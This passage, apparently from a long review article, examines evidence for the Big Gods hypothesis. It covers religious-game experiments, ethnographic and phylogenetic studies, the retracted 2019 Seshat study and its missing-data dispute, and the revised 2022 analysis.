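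These results are all correlations, so belief in a strict god may make people fair, or being raised to be fair may lead people to imagine a strict god. To find out, Lang and colleagues randomly reminded some players of the moralizing god, for instance by having them play in a temple or on a cloth printed with religious images. Other players were reminded of a local god or the police, or were not reminded of anything.

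Players reminded of the moralizing god gave distant believers no more than players who had no reminder. But they gave more than players reminded of a local god, by 0.63 coins out of ten when the alternative was keeping the money. Lang and colleagues suggest that most players without a reminder were already close to an even split, which left little room for a reminder to increase giving. They add that the labels on the cups mentioned religion and may have acted as a reminder for everybody. Both explanations are reasonable, but the claim that belief in a moralizing god causes people to give more to distant believers still has little experimental support in these societies.

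Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Gods are watching and so what?* cites a study by Ge and colleagues that found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and donations. It also cites a study by Townsend and colleagues in which the Ik of Uganda gave more to a needy neighbour after a reminder that spirits might punish them.

### Does it matter what the god cares about?

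A god can be watchful and punitive without caring much about theft. In *Gods are watching and so what?*, Bendixen and colleagues used the game data from up to 15 sites to test whether the god's moral concerns themselves made a difference. They registered their analysis plan in advance and relied on players' answers to an open question about what makes the god angry, rather than on ratings of the god.

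One person might answer theft, lying and murder, and another missed prayers, forbidden food and theft. Coders classed an answer as moral if it concerned behaviour that helps or harms other people, so the first person's list is entirely moral and the second's is one third moral. If moral concerns drive cooperation, the first person should give more to distant believers than the second.

Bendixen and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind, with more than a thousand players in each game. In the dice game between self and a distant believer, there were hints of an effect at four sites, where people whose lists were entirely moral were around 5 percentage points more likely to give away each coin than people whose lists contained nothing moral. But these estimates were also compatible with almost no difference. In the choice between a local and a distant believer, nearly all the estimates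 were close to zero. Differences in the free division were small and inconsistent. The results were similar when the researchers counted only offences connected with sharing and exchange, and when they used direct ratings of how much the god cared about punishing theft, lying and murder.

This result is consistent with Lang and colleagues' finding because the two analyses examined different properties of the god. In Bendixen and colleagues' models, people who believed in a more punitive and especially a more knowledgeable god still generally played more fairly. That fits the inequality for obeying a norm, which has no term for the content of the rule. Someone who thinks a god sees everything may avoid cheating at dice even if they believe the god is mainly angered by neglected shrines.

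Alternatively, people may assume their gods care about morality even when they don't mention it. The researchers chose every god in the analysis for its interest in how people treat each other. A believer who lists only missed prayers may still assume the god disapproves of stealing, so the number of moral items listed would be a poor measure of what the believer expects.

Purzycki, Willard and colleagues offer evidence for this in *The Moralization Bias of Gods' Minds*. They analysed how people at the same 15 sites rated, from 0 to 4, how important it was to each god to punish liars, thieves and murderers. They focused mainly on the local gods, which the researchers had chosen for being less moralistic, and estimated a 63 percent chance that a person would credit such a god with at least some concern for punishing these wrongdoers.

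The number is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five possible answers counted as "some concern", so random answers would have produced a figure of 80 percent. Purzycki and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say the answers do not look random. The figures also ranged from 92 percent for the spirit-masters of Tyva, a republic in Siberia, to 21 percent for a forest spirit among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Most of the low figures came from Christian communities where people often regarded the local spirits as malevolent or as rivals to Christianity. The missionaries' God may have taken over a moral role that the spirits once had.

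Earlier work in Tyva is more convincing. When Purzycki asked Tyvans what angers their spirit-masters, they mostly listed pollution and overuse of natural resources. But when he asked directly what the spirits know and care about, they were more likely to say yes to questions about moral behaviour than to questions about other facts. A general habit of saying yes would not explain this difference.

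The two explanations have different consequences for the Big Gods hypothesis. If only watching and punishing matter, the gods who helped strangers cooperate did not need to care about morality, and fear of a god concerned with ritual instead might have worked as well. If people everywhere assume that gods are moral, then moral concern may be essential, but belief in it varies too little for a study of this kind to detect its effect. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to study people who firmly believe in a powerful god and are equally sure that it doesn't care how they treat each other.

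Bendixen and colleagues also caution that dividing coins between cups may not resemble any situation in which players normally think of their god. They add that the study had too little data to show whether moral concerns matter more when the god is also watchful.

### Counting gods in the ethnographic record

Games show how living believers behave, but the hypothesis is about whole societies, which researchers long studied through written descriptions by anthropologists, missionaries and travellers. The Victorian anthropologist E. B. Tylor concluded from such reports that the religions of "savages" had almost no moral element, and that gods began to enforce ethics only in "higher" cultures. Versions of that idea have persisted since.

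The sociologist Guy Swanson ran the first large statistical test in *The Birth of the Gods* (1960). He and two assistants converted ethnographies of fifty societies into numerical codes. In Purzycki's later review of the results, the sources described supernatural reward or punishment for helping or harming other members in 33 of the 49 societies with usable information, or 67 percent. The figure was 53 percent even among the smallest societies, those of fewer than fifty people, and 45 percent among those that lived by hunting, fishing or gathering. Such beliefs were more common where people differed in wealth.

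When Swanson found no mention of a belief in a source, he counted the belief as absent. He reasoned that Western observers would notice a god like their own. But ethnographers might equally have left out what seemed familiar and written about what seemed strange, so the true share may be higher than 67 percent.

He also coded a narrower variable, whether a society had a high god. This variable passed into the two databases that most later researchers used, the Ethnographic Atlas and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. It has four values: absent or not reported, present but inactive, active but not supportive of human morality, and active and supportive of it. Many later studies found that moralizing high gods were associated with larger or more complex societies.

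The high-gods variable is a poor measure of moralizing supernatural punishment because it ignores every spirit, ancestor and lesser god. The Ainu of Japan are coded "absent or not reported", yet an ethnographer wrote that they attribute illness to offences against deities and against fellow Ainu. The same code is used whether sources report that a belief is absent or simply don't mention it. For the Abipón of Paraguay, the code is based partly on the account of an eighteenth-century missionary who called native Americans "slow, dull, and stupid".

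Purzycki's own counts from the standard sample suggest that moralizing high gods are much more common in societies with more political hierarchy, although he thinks the sample shows little relation between the two. Excluding missing data, 8 percent of societies with no authority above the local community have a moralizing high god, compared with 30, 35 and 61 percent of those with one, two and three levels of authority. The share drops to 17 percent with four levels, but that group has only twelve societies.

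A better reason for doubt is that the correlation may partly reflect the spread of two related religions, which is Galton's problem again. Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) note in *Pulotu* that most of the moralizing high gods in the two databases belong to Christian and Islamic cultures. The Atlas even codes the Chamorro of the Mariana Islands as having a moralizing high god, although they got theirs from Christian missionaries.

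Purzycki concludes that the link between religion and morality is common around the world, and that researchers lost sight of this by focusing on high gods. He gives examples from many small societies. Some Ju/'hoansi foragers in southern Africa say the spirits of the dead come to kill people who are quarrelsome and unpleasant. The Paliyan of southern India believe their gods punish incest, theft or murder with an accident or illness.

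Examples can show that Tylor was wrong, but not how common such beliefs are. Swanson's figures are better evidence of that, and they suggest the beliefs are widespread but not universal. Purzycki's "link" is also broader than MSP. It covers gods who punish, gods who serve as models of virtue, and rituals that strengthen a community. So a society could have the link without anyone fearing that a spirit will punish theft.

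### What a family tree of languages can show

A correlation between gods and chiefs doesn't show which came first, and most of the societies in question left no early writing. Watts and colleagues addressed this problem by using a family tree of Austronesian languages. These languages spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island, diverging as groups of settlers moved on. Linguists can estimate how closely two languages are related by counting the basic words both inherited from a common source, and they can use these estimates to build a dated tree. Settlers took their customs with them as well as their words, so the tree is also a rough guide to the descent of cultures.

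The researchers place each recorded culture at the tip of its branch and note whether it had a particular belief and whether it was politically complex, which gives four possible combinations. A computer model then estimates how often cultures must have changed from one combination to another to produce the pattern at the tips.

Suppose a group of island societies descends from people who had neither a belief in punishing spirits nor powerful chiefs. Today, many of the societies have the belief but not the chiefs, almost none have the chiefs without the belief, and those with both are closely related to societies with only the belief. The simplest history is that the belief came first. More generally, if the belief helped build complex societies, cultures that held it should have gained complexity at a higher rate than cultures that didn't, whereas if complexity led to the belief, complex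 cultures should have gained the belief at a higher rate than simple ones.

Watts and colleagues applied this method to 96 cultures in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (2015). Belief in broad supernatural punishment, by any of a wide range of agents, tended to come before political complexity and apparently helped drive it. Belief in moralizing high gods tended to come afterwards. Cultures with such a god did not become complex any faster, but cultures that were already complex were quicker to acquire one.

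The difference probably arose because the two beliefs spread in different ways. According to Nautilus' *Which comes first big cities or big gods*, 37 of the 96 cultures had broad supernatural punishment, but only six had moralizing high gods, mostly in Southeast Asia. Parts of that region had been in contact with Hindu, Buddhist and Muslim peoples for centuries. Watts and colleagues describe a possible case of borrowing on Borneo, where the name of the Ngaju sky god Hatara may come from the Hindu god Batara Guru. If complex societies traded more with distant peoples, they had more chances to adopt a foreign high god, and they would have done so after becoming complex.

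This result counts against the early version of the Big Gods hypothesis if "big" means a supreme creator, but it supports the more general idea that fear of supernatural punishment helped societies grow, since ancestors and minor spirits can punish too. However, six cases are very few for estimating how fast a belief appears. The politically complex cultures in the sample were chiefdoms and island states, so the study provides little evidence about the growth of empires.

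The method assumes that cultures mostly inherit their traits, and religious beliefs may not fit this assumption. *Pulotu* gives the example of Simbo and Roviana, two neighbouring cultures in the Solomon Islands that both practised headhunting. The model infers that they inherited the practice from a common ancestor, but they also traded regularly, so one may have learned it from the other. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* reports that belief in high gods fitted the family tree worst of all the traits studied, as one would expect if societies often gain, lose or borrow it. But it also cites a study by Currie and Mace in which belief in high gods changed slowly in Austronesian and Bantu societies, so the question isn't settled.

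Archaeologists can check some inferences of this kind. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes how Currie and colleagues used the Austronesian tree to infer that the ancestors of the Oceanic peoples had no government above the local community. Excavations of sites from that period have found only small settlements, which is consistent with the inference. Excavations cannot show in the same way whether the people who lived there believed that their ancestors punished liars.

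The figure of 37 cultures out of 96 is also low compared with Swanson's two thirds, and some of the sources may have left out beliefs that existed. If these omissions were mainly in simple societies, they hid cases that would suggest belief in punishment came first, so they probably didn't create the result. They would still change what it means, because if nearly every small society already believed in punishing spirits, that belief could not explain why only some of these societies became large.

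The difference may have been how far the spirits' authority reached. Tyvans said that their spirit-masters know and care less about behaviour far from the spirits' territory. Such a spirit can protect a local pasture but not a bargain made far away. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that a god tied to one place gives distant communities no shared identity. Testing this version of the hypothesis requires evidence about how far gods' authority reached. A database that records only whether a belief was present would show no change when the spirit of one valley became the god of a kingdom.

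## The 2019 Seshat study and its missing data

Researchers who use language trees have to infer the order of past events from cultures that outsiders described in recent centuries. The founders of Seshat wanted to establish that order directly from the historical record, century by century. In 2019 they published a worldwide test of whether moralizing gods came before or after the growth of large societies. They retracted it in 2021, after critics showed that the database had no information about belief in such gods for most of the societies and dates in the analysis.

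### How history becomes data

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) describes how the database's designers chose which regions to cover. They divided the world into ten parts and chose three regions in each: one where complex societies arose early, such as Egypt, one where they arose late, such as Iceland, and one in between, such as Japan. The regions average about 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lebanon.

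For each of the 30 regions, researchers listed the polities that had controlled it. A polity is an independent political unit, though the database also counts a cluster of similar villages as a polity. They sampled the list every hundred years, so the data for 300 CE describe whichever polity controlled the region then. The data cover the whole polity, including the parts outside the region. If an empire of 20 million people conquers a valley of 10,000, the valley's recorded population jumps to 20 million.

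Research assistants collected the information from published scholarship, with advice from historians and archaeologists. For most questions they entered a number or a code of present, absent or unknown. Where the evidence was indirect, they could enter "inferred present" or "inferred absent". For example, if a kingdom left thousands of tax records and none mentions coins, an assistant might reasonably enter coinage as inferred absent. If no records survive and archaeologists have hardly dug there, the right code is unknown.

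The researchers condensed 51 variables into one score for sociopolitical complexity. The score runs from 0 for the least complex society in the data, in Illinois around 400 BCE, to 1 for the most complex, in China around 1900.

The 2019 study used the term "moralizing gods" for its version of MSP. A polity had moralizing gods if its people believed in a high god who enforced morality, or in supernatural punishment for unfairness, for failing to reciprocate or for disloyalty to the group. Any one of these beliefs was enough. Researchers coded moralizing gods as absent only if they had a description of the society's religion and it included none of these beliefs. Coding them as present therefore took much less evidence than coding them as absent.

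### The before-and-after comparison

The 2019 study, a short article in *Nature*, covered 414 polities in 30 regions over 10,000 years. Whitehouse and colleagues found evidence of moralizing gods before colonial rule in 20 of the regions. The earliest evidence came from Egypt, where people around 2800 BCE believed that supernatural powers enforced *maat*, or order. By about 500 BCE, Romans believed that the gods punished oath-breakers.

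If moralizing gods helped societies grow, complexity should have risen faster after those gods appeared than before. Twelve regions had data on complexity for both periods. In each region, the researchers compared how much complexity grew in the century before the gods first appeared and in the century after. They repeated this for 200 years on each side, then 300, and so on up to 2,000 where the data allowed, which gave 200 comparisons in all.

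On average, complexity grew more than five times faster before the gods appeared than after. The difference was statistically significant in ten of the twelve regions, and no region showed significantly faster growth afterwards. The researchers varied their assumptions in 16 ways, and each time found that growth was faster before the gods appeared.

The researchers also reported that in ten of the twelve regions, moralizing gods appeared within a century of the complexity score passing 0.6, which corresponds to a population of about one million. They called societies above this threshold megasocieties. Among the ten regions with no moralizing gods before colonial rule, only one had passed the threshold. It did so under the short-lived Inca Empire, with a score of just 0.61.

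Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods were not needed to build large societies but might have helped hold diverse empires together. They gave a larger role to organised ritual, meaning daily or weekly ceremonies or a hierarchy of priests. Such ritual appeared on average 1,100 years before moralizing gods, but their tests did not clearly show that societies grew faster once they had it.

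In Scientific American's *Big Religion May Have Gotten Too Much Credit*, Russell Gray, who had worked on the Austronesian study, called the letter by far the best thing he had seen from the Seshat project. He later co-wrote the critique that led to the letter's retraction.

### What happened to the unknowns

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) critiqued the study in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. They checked the codes and found that 490 of the 801 observations, or 61 percent, were "unknown" or "suspected unknown" (an unknown that no expert had reviewed). Only 12 were known absences. The analysis in the 2019 letter had treated all 490 as absences, and the letter did not mention this.

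The accepted manuscript of the critique, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), traces the change to the letter's computer code. In the regression that tested whether gods and complexity went together, one line replaced every missing value with a zero, the code for absent. The change was harder to see in the before-and-after comparison, where the program kept only the centuries when moralizing gods were present and took the earliest as their first appearance. Every earlier century therefore counted as a time without such gods, even if no one knew what people believed then.

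Only one of the twelve regions, the Middle Yellow River valley in China, had a known absence before the first appearance. In the other eleven, every earlier value was unknown.

This can produce a threshold. Suppose, for example, that belief in a punishing god begins in a region in century 3, but writing arrives only in century 6, along with a larger state.

| Century | Complexity | Belief in fact | Database code | Code after the change |
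|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | absent | unknown | absent |
| 2 | 0.22 | absent | unknown | absent |
| 3 | 0.25 | present | unknown | absent |
| 4 | 0.35 | present | unknown | absent |
| 5 | 0.48 | present | unknown | absent |
| 6 | 0.62 | present | present | present |
| 7 | 0.66 | present | present | present |
| 8 | 0.68 | present | present | present |
| 9 | 0.70 | present | present | present |

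A researcher who uses the last column will conclude that the god appeared just as complexity passed 0.6. Complexity rose by 0.37 in the three centuries before this date and by only 0.08 in the three centuries after, so growth seems to come first. But the belief actually began in century 3. Complexity rose by 0.05 in the two centuries before that and by 0.23 in the two centuries after, so the faster growth came after the belief began.

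But the database codes would be the same if the belief had begun in century 6, so the researcher can't tell which history is correct without other evidence about the first five centuries.

A researcher who treats every unknown as an absence assumes that a society with moralizing gods always leaves a record of them that reaches the database. Suppose 40 percent of both small and large societies have such gods, but records survive for only 10 percent of small societies and 90 percent of large ones. The researcher would find the belief in 4 of 100 small societies and 36 of 100 large ones, and would wrongly conclude that size matters. Counting only societies with records would give the correct 40 percent for both groups, as long as records survive equally well for societies with and without the belief.

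The letter's regression implied that moralizing gods would be present in only about 2 percent of cases among societies with below-median complexity. Beheim and colleagues compare this with the Austronesian data, in which 27 of 74 cultures with little political hierarchy believed in broad supernatural punishment. Swanson's older sample also suggests a higher rate. These are mostly descriptions from recent centuries, so they don't show when the beliefs began, but they make the 2 percent estimate implausible.

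The critics' example of the Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea is less convincing. Seshat codes them as having no moralizing gods, although according to a source it cites, demigods created the institutions behind their moral norms. A demigod can create such institutions without punishing people who break the norms, so Seshat's code may be right.

### Forward bias

Even without any mistake in the analysis, the first surviving record of a belief will usually be later than the belief itself. This is forward bias. Beheim and colleagues describe five steps between a belief and its entry in Seshat:

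1. A community comes to believe that a god or other supernatural power punishes some kinds of wrongdoing.
2. The wrongdoing has to include unfairness, failure to reciprocate or disloyalty. The 2019 analysis left out other moral concerns, such as murder and theft.
3. Somebody has to write the belief down in enough detail for a coder to recognise it.
4. The text has to survive, and modern scholars have to find it, decipher it and describe it.
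5. Seshat's researchers have to find the scholarship and enter it correctly.

A delay at any step makes the recorded date later. In Hawaii the long delay was at the third step. Archaeologists know much about how the islands' population grew, but Hawaiians had no writing before Europeans arrived, so Seshat dates their first moralizing gods to the arrival of the Europeans who wrote the beliefs down. Comparisons with other Polynesian societies suggest that Hawaiians feared punishing spirits well before that. Hawaii illustrates the problem but did not cause the main result, because it was not one of the twelve regions in the before-and-after comparison.

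The Mesopotamian sun god Shamash is the first moralizing god recorded for Susiana in south-western Iran, one of the twelve regions. The database lists him as an active god from about 2250 BCE, when he first appears in writing, but he appears in images at least 500 years earlier. The images show that people already worshipped him, but not that they expected him to punish wrongdoing.

Forward bias affects the dates for belief more than the dates for social complexity, because archaeologists can estimate complexity from monuments, coins and the size of settlements, which survive without writing. The dates for growth in complexity are therefore likely to be nearly right, while the dates for belief are too late, so growth seems to come first.

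Whitehouse and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that writing came before moralizing gods in nine of the twelve regions, by 400 years on average, so people who believed in such gods could have recorded it. This argument is reasonable where many religious texts survive from those centuries, but weak where people used writing mainly to keep accounts or where writing died out. In the Kachi Plain, in modern Pakistan, writing first appears in 2500 BCE, is absent from the next two polities, and returns only in 300 BCE, at the same time as moralizing gods appear.

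### Moving the dates

To test how much the result depended on exact dates, Beheim and colleagues moved the gods' first appearance in all twelve regions one century earlier, the smallest step the data allow. This reversed the result, with complexity growing faster after the gods appeared than before.

Much of this sensitivity comes from conquest. The Deccan, in India, has a recorded population of 20,000 in 400 BCE. In 300 BCE, when it belongs to an empire, the recorded population is 18 million, and the data also show writing and moralizing gods. By 200 BCE the population is back to 20,000. The Deccan's complexity score rises from 0.31 to 0.88 and then returns to 0.31. The 2019 comparison counted the rise as growth before the gods and the fall as decline after them. If the gods arrived a century earlier, the same rise counts as growth after them. Neither version measures an effect of belief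 on the people of the Deccan.

In three of the regions, moralizing gods first appear in the record with a conquering empire, and in three others with missionaries. Beheim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the remaining six. The table combines their published results for periods of up to 700 years with results for up to 2,000 years from the accepted manuscript.

| Regions | First appearance | Up to 700 years on each side | Up to 2,000 years on each side |
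|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | as recorded | faster growth before gods | faster growth before gods |
| All twelve | 100 years earlier | faster growth after gods | faster growth after gods |
| Six without conquest or mission | as recorded | no clear difference | faster growth before gods |
| Six without conquest or mission | 100 years earlier | no clear difference | faster growth before gods |
| Six without conquest or mission | 300 years earlier | faster growth after gods | faster growth after gods |

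The reversal after a shift of a single century is the critique's most striking result, but, as the manuscript acknowledges, it depends on the same conquests and missions that distorted the original comparison. The six other regions give a fairer and more informative test. In those regions, the 2019 result over the long period holds after a shift of 100 years but not after a shift of 300.

The method also exaggerated how certain these results were. It treated the 200 comparisons as independent, although they came from only twelve regions and overlapped heavily. For example, the growth over 300 years in Egypt includes the growth over 200. When Beheim and colleagues used a model that accounted for the grouping, growth over the 700-year periods was still faster before moralizing gods appeared, at about 0.03 points per century against 0.007 afterward, but with so few regions the difference was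 no longer statistically significant. Societies that already score 0.74 out of 1 also have little room to grow.

Beheim and colleagues then estimated when belief in moralizing gods began. They fitted a model to only the known observations and used it to predict belief in the centuries without data. The model placed the emergence of moralizing gods about 958 years before the first record, with a standard error of 210 years.

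That figure is much less secure than its standard error suggests. Moralizing gods were present in 299 of the 311 known observations, so a model fitted to them will predict such gods almost everywhere. The least complex societies matter most, but only 8 of the 390 observations with complexity scores below 0.4 have a known code. The model also assumes that, among equally complex societies, the chance of a known code doesn't depend on whether moralizing gods were present. That is doubtful, because Seshat's rules require more evidence to code an absence than a presence.

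The critics also filled in the unknowns at random, coding either 96 percent or half of them as "present". The threshold disappeared both times, which was almost inevitable because they assigned the belief to small and large societies at the same rate. These tests show that the threshold depended on how researchers filled the gaps, but not which way of filling them is right.

### The defence and the retraction

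The critics posted a first version of their paper in May 2019, and Patrick Savage, a lead author on the letter, replied within days. In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, Savage (2019) argued that forward bias could not apply to the six regions where the gods came from outside. Historians know that the Achaemenid Empire brought Zoroastrianism to what is now Pakistan, so it makes no sense to assume that the religion was there a century earlier. In the other six regions, he calculated, a shift of 100 years reversed none of the results, 200 years reversed one, 300 reversed two, and it took 500 to reverse three.

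Savage was right about Zoroastrianism, but the hypothesis concerns any belief in moralizing punishment, and people in the region may have feared other gods before the Achaemenids came. The dataset codes those centuries as unknown. Savage also considered 500 years an extremely large margin of error, but the images of Shamash predate the texts by that much.

Savage added that the letter had recoded unknown values as absences only in the regression, which tested whether moralizing gods and social complexity were associated, not which came first. Beheim and colleagues disagree, and they are right that the code for the before-and-after comparison also treated the unknown centuries as times without moralizing gods. Savage's stronger point was that the association remained in the critics' reanalysis, although they found it to be far weaker.

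Both sides revised what they first posted. Whitehouse, Currie and colleagues withdrew an early draft of their formal response, *Reply to Beheim et al* (2019), after finding an error in their data and code. They said the error did not affect their conclusions. The critics' first version was titled *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019). The published title states only that the treatment of missing data determined the conclusions, but the summary still says that moralizing gods came first.

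*Nature* took about 21 months to accept the critique, according to Retraction Watch (2021), a website that reports on withdrawn research. The authors retracted the letter on 7 July 2021. In the notice, they acknowledged that they should have labelled moralizing gods as "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the database, instead of leaving them as "unknown" and converting the unknowns to zeros during the analysis. They said the revised data and analyses still strongly supported their conclusions, but differed enough from the letter to warrant a retraction.

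In the notice, Whitehouse and colleagues admit a procedural error but defend their historical claim. Their proposed remedy is an improvement, because an inferred absence in a public database comes with a reason that other historians can challenge, whereas readers of the letter could not have known about the zeros. But the new label adds no evidence, so if an expert infers absence only because no text mentions the belief, forward bias is as strong as before. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2022) presents the corrected analysis. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing.

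### The historians' objections

Other critics doubted the data that Seshat had recorded. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020) wrote on behalf of the Database of Religious History, a rival project in which scholars code the societies they study. Several of them, including Edward Slingerland, also signed the critique by Beheim and colleagues, and Slingerland had helped develop the Big Gods hypothesis. These critics were not neutral, but their objections deserve attention.

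According to the letter, coding religion required experts "every step of the way", but Slingerland and colleagues found that the public data named no expert reviewer for 63 percent of the polities. The scholar credited with checking the most polities (49, from Mongolia to Cambodia) told them she had not coded or checked any. After Slingerland's group raised the discrepancies, the Seshat team changed many of the credits. Savage had told Scientific American that the team consulted dozens of experts but could not have found scholars to check all 47,613 records.

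Slingerland and colleagues also objected to what they called data pasting, the copying of one observation into later periods. For the Middle Yellow River valley, they traced 110 codes on religion and ritual to 16 separate observations. Coders had applied a remark about ritual under the Shang dynasty, which ended in the eleventh century BCE, to every later polity up to the Ming, which fell in 1644. Data pasting makes a tradition seem to have lasted for millennia when nobody had looked for change, and it makes the evidence seem several times larger than it is.

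The critics made a related complaint about data filling, the use of general works as evidence about particular places. To code religion in Mongolia under the Qing dynasty, a research assistant cited an introductory book on Buddhism that describes monks collecting food on daily rounds. The critics said there were no such rounds in Qing China.

When Slingerland and his colleagues compared Seshat's codes for 12 early Chinese polities with those in their own database, fewer than a third agreed. Peter Turchin, a founder of Seshat, complained in a blog post, *they call it coding errors*, that Slingerland had counted every difference between the databases as Seshat's mistake. His complaint is fair, since a disagreement alone can't show which side is wrong, but so little agreement suggests that these questions are hard to code reliably.

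The disputed codes did not always affect the main result. Following one specialist, Seshat recorded moralizing gods as absent under the late Shang, but two specialists in the rival database disagreed. This was the only known absence before a first appearance in any of the twelve regions. But Savage found that even when the gods' appearance in China was moved back to the late Shang, complexity still grew significantly faster before the gods appeared than afterward. The late Shang already scored 0.70 for complexity, well above the supposed threshold.

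The historians argued that Seshat had dated the first moralizing high god in Susiana almost two thousand years too late, because hymns and royal curses already called on Shamash as a judge in the Akkadian period. However, the letter's main comparison counted any kind of moralizing punishment, and it already dated the first such belief in Susiana to about 2200 BCE because of Shamash. Correcting the date for high gods would therefore hardly change that comparison.

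The Seshat team replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues, 2020). They said the complaints about pasting, filling and the role of experts misunderstood or misrepresented their methods, and that none of these complaints called the main findings into question.

In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) later replied to three other critiques. They said they had never claimed that moralizing gods played a decisive role in building complex societies; they had tested that idea and found that the evidence did not support it. They denied that coding reduces religion to something simpler, and described the database as a changing set of answers to particular research questions, not an encyclopedia. This is a sensible defence of using codes, but it does not help to decide what to code when the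 sources contain no information.

### What each side had established

By 2024 the critics had shown that the original data could not support the letter's claim that complex societies came before moralizing gods. In eleven of twelve regions, the researchers had no evidence that moralizing gods were absent before the first record of them. The threshold of one million people may be the size at which societies began to produce and keep religious texts, or at which literate outsiders took an interest in those societies.

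The critics had not shown that moralizing gods came first. Their best evidence was a model fitted to the known cases, which included very few small societies and hardly any where moralizing gods were recorded as absent. The 2019 letter showed that much of the recorded growth in complexity came before the earliest surviving evidence of moralizing gods, and that in several regions a particular moralizing religion arrived from a society that was already large. Both findings are compatible with older local beliefs that nobody wrote down.

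The early version of the Big Gods hypothesis, in which belief in moralizing gods started the growth of large societies, had therefore been neither refuted nor given much support. To test it properly, researchers would need societies that left detailed religious texts before their main period of growth. If a society's texts discussed at length what angered the gods but never mentioned how people treated each other, that would be good evidence that the society had no moralizing gods. Few regions are likely to have such texts, because writing usually spread along with the growth that researchers want to explain.

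## The revised Seshat analysis and the dispute over causes

After the retraction, the Seshat team recoded its data on religion and published new results in 2022, in a special issue of the journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior* that also included replies from critics. The main article, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, gives each society a graded score for MSP instead of a yes or no, and tests other possible causes, such as warfare and agriculture. The researchers conclude that social complexity and MSP rose together because warfare and agriculture drove both, and that neither caused the other.

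### Scoring a religion

For each polity, the researchers asked ten yes-or-no questions about supernatural punishment and reward and combined seven of the answers into the MSP score. A polity with all seven features scores 1, and each absent feature halves the score, so the minimum is 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.008.

Suppose the people of an island kingdom believe that their ancestors send illness to the families of thieves and oath-breakers.

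| Feature | Island kingdom | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: the powers care mainly about how people treat each other | Absent (the ancestors mainly want offerings) | 0.5 |
| Certain: punishment is predictable | Absent (many thieves stay healthy) | 0.25 |
| Broad: it covers many kinds of wrongdoing | Absent (only theft and broken oaths) | 0.125 |
| Targeted: it falls on the guilty person | Absent (the whole family falls ill) | 0.0625 |
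| Rulers: it applies to rulers | Present | 0.0625 |
| Elites: they hold the belief | Present | 0.0625 |
| Commoners: they hold the belief | Present | 0.0625 |

The kingdom scores only 0.06, although everyone in it, including the king, fears punishment for theft. A simple count of features would give it three out of seven, or 0.43. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) reports that the results did not change when the researchers reran their analysis with a count of this kind.

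Under the halving rule, a single absent feature lowers a society's MSP score to 0.5, so only societies with all seven features score above 0.8, and those missing three or more score below 0.2. Most polities fall into one of these two groups. A jump from low to high therefore usually marks the arrival of a thoroughly moralizing religion, such as Christianity. The island kingdom could have feared its ancestors for a thousand years before its score jumped.

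### Three centuries after the threshold

The researchers again combined 51 variables into one measure of complexity, but they now scaled it so that each extra point corresponds to a tenfold increase in population. A score of 3 means about 1,000 people and a score of 6 about a million. Polities fall into two clusters, chiefdoms with a few thousand people and states with a million or more. The researchers put the dividing line at 5.3, or about 200,000 people.

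Nineteen regions crossed this threshold. The researchers aligned the regions' histories so that each crossing fell at year zero, then averaged the changes in MSP before and after it. On average, MSP rose from low to high about 300 years after the crossing, and the great majority of the increases came after the period when complexity grew fastest.

This counts against the early version of the Big Gods hypothesis if "big gods" means a fully moralizing religion. The order is less clear for milder beliefs. The first of the seven features appeared on average about 1,000 years before moral concern became primary, although the median gap was only 450 years. Some form of MSP may therefore have come before the threshold in many regions, just as broad supernatural punishment apparently came before political complexity in the Austronesian family tree. Forward bias could also account for a lag of 300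 years, since the sun god Shamash appears in images at least 500 years before he appears in texts.

### The regression, term by term

To compare possible causes, the researchers used dynamic regression, which predicts a variable from its own past and from the past values of possible causes. Their equation for MSP is:

Y(i,t) = a + Σ b(τ)·Y(i,t−τ) + c·Σ exp(−δ(i,j)/d)·Y(j,t−1) + h·Σ w(i,j)·Y(j,t−1) + Σ g(k)·X(k,i,t−1) + ε(i,t)

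Y(i,t) is the MSP score of region i in century t, a is a constant, and Σ means "add up". The other terms are:

- **Own past:** b(τ) measures how strongly the region's score τ centuries ago predicts its score now.
- **Neighbours:** c measures the influence of other regions' scores a century ago, which shrinks with their distance δ. With d set at 1,000 kilometres, a region 1,000 kilometres away has a weight of 0.37, and one 3,000 kilometres away has a weight of 0.05.
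- **Shared language:** h measures the influence of societies with related languages. The weight w is 1 for the same language, 0.5 for a close relative, 0.25 for a distant relative in the same family and 0 otherwise.
- **Possible causes:** each X is something like cavalry or farm productivity, measured a century earlier, and g is the strength of its association with MSP.
- **Error:** ε is whatever the other terms fail to predict.

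The neighbour and language terms are meant to deal with Galton's problem. The researchers fitted many versions of the equation and preferred the one that predicted best after a penalty for each extra term.

They measured warfare in two ways, by whether a society had cavalry and by a score for military technology that combines 46 variables on weapons, armour, war animals and fortifications. Farm productivity is the yield of the main crop in tons per hectare per year. The table shows the preferred model and a second version that leaves out past values of MSP. The coefficients are standardized, so they can be compared within a column.

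| Predictor, one century earlier | With MSP's own past | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.613 | – |
| MSP squared | −0.200 | – |
| Farm productivity | 0.095 | 0.509 |
| Farm productivity squared | −0.061 | −0.309 |
| Cavalry | 0.095 | 0.278 |
| Military technology | 0.052 | 0.344 |
| Herding | 0.031 | 0.209 |
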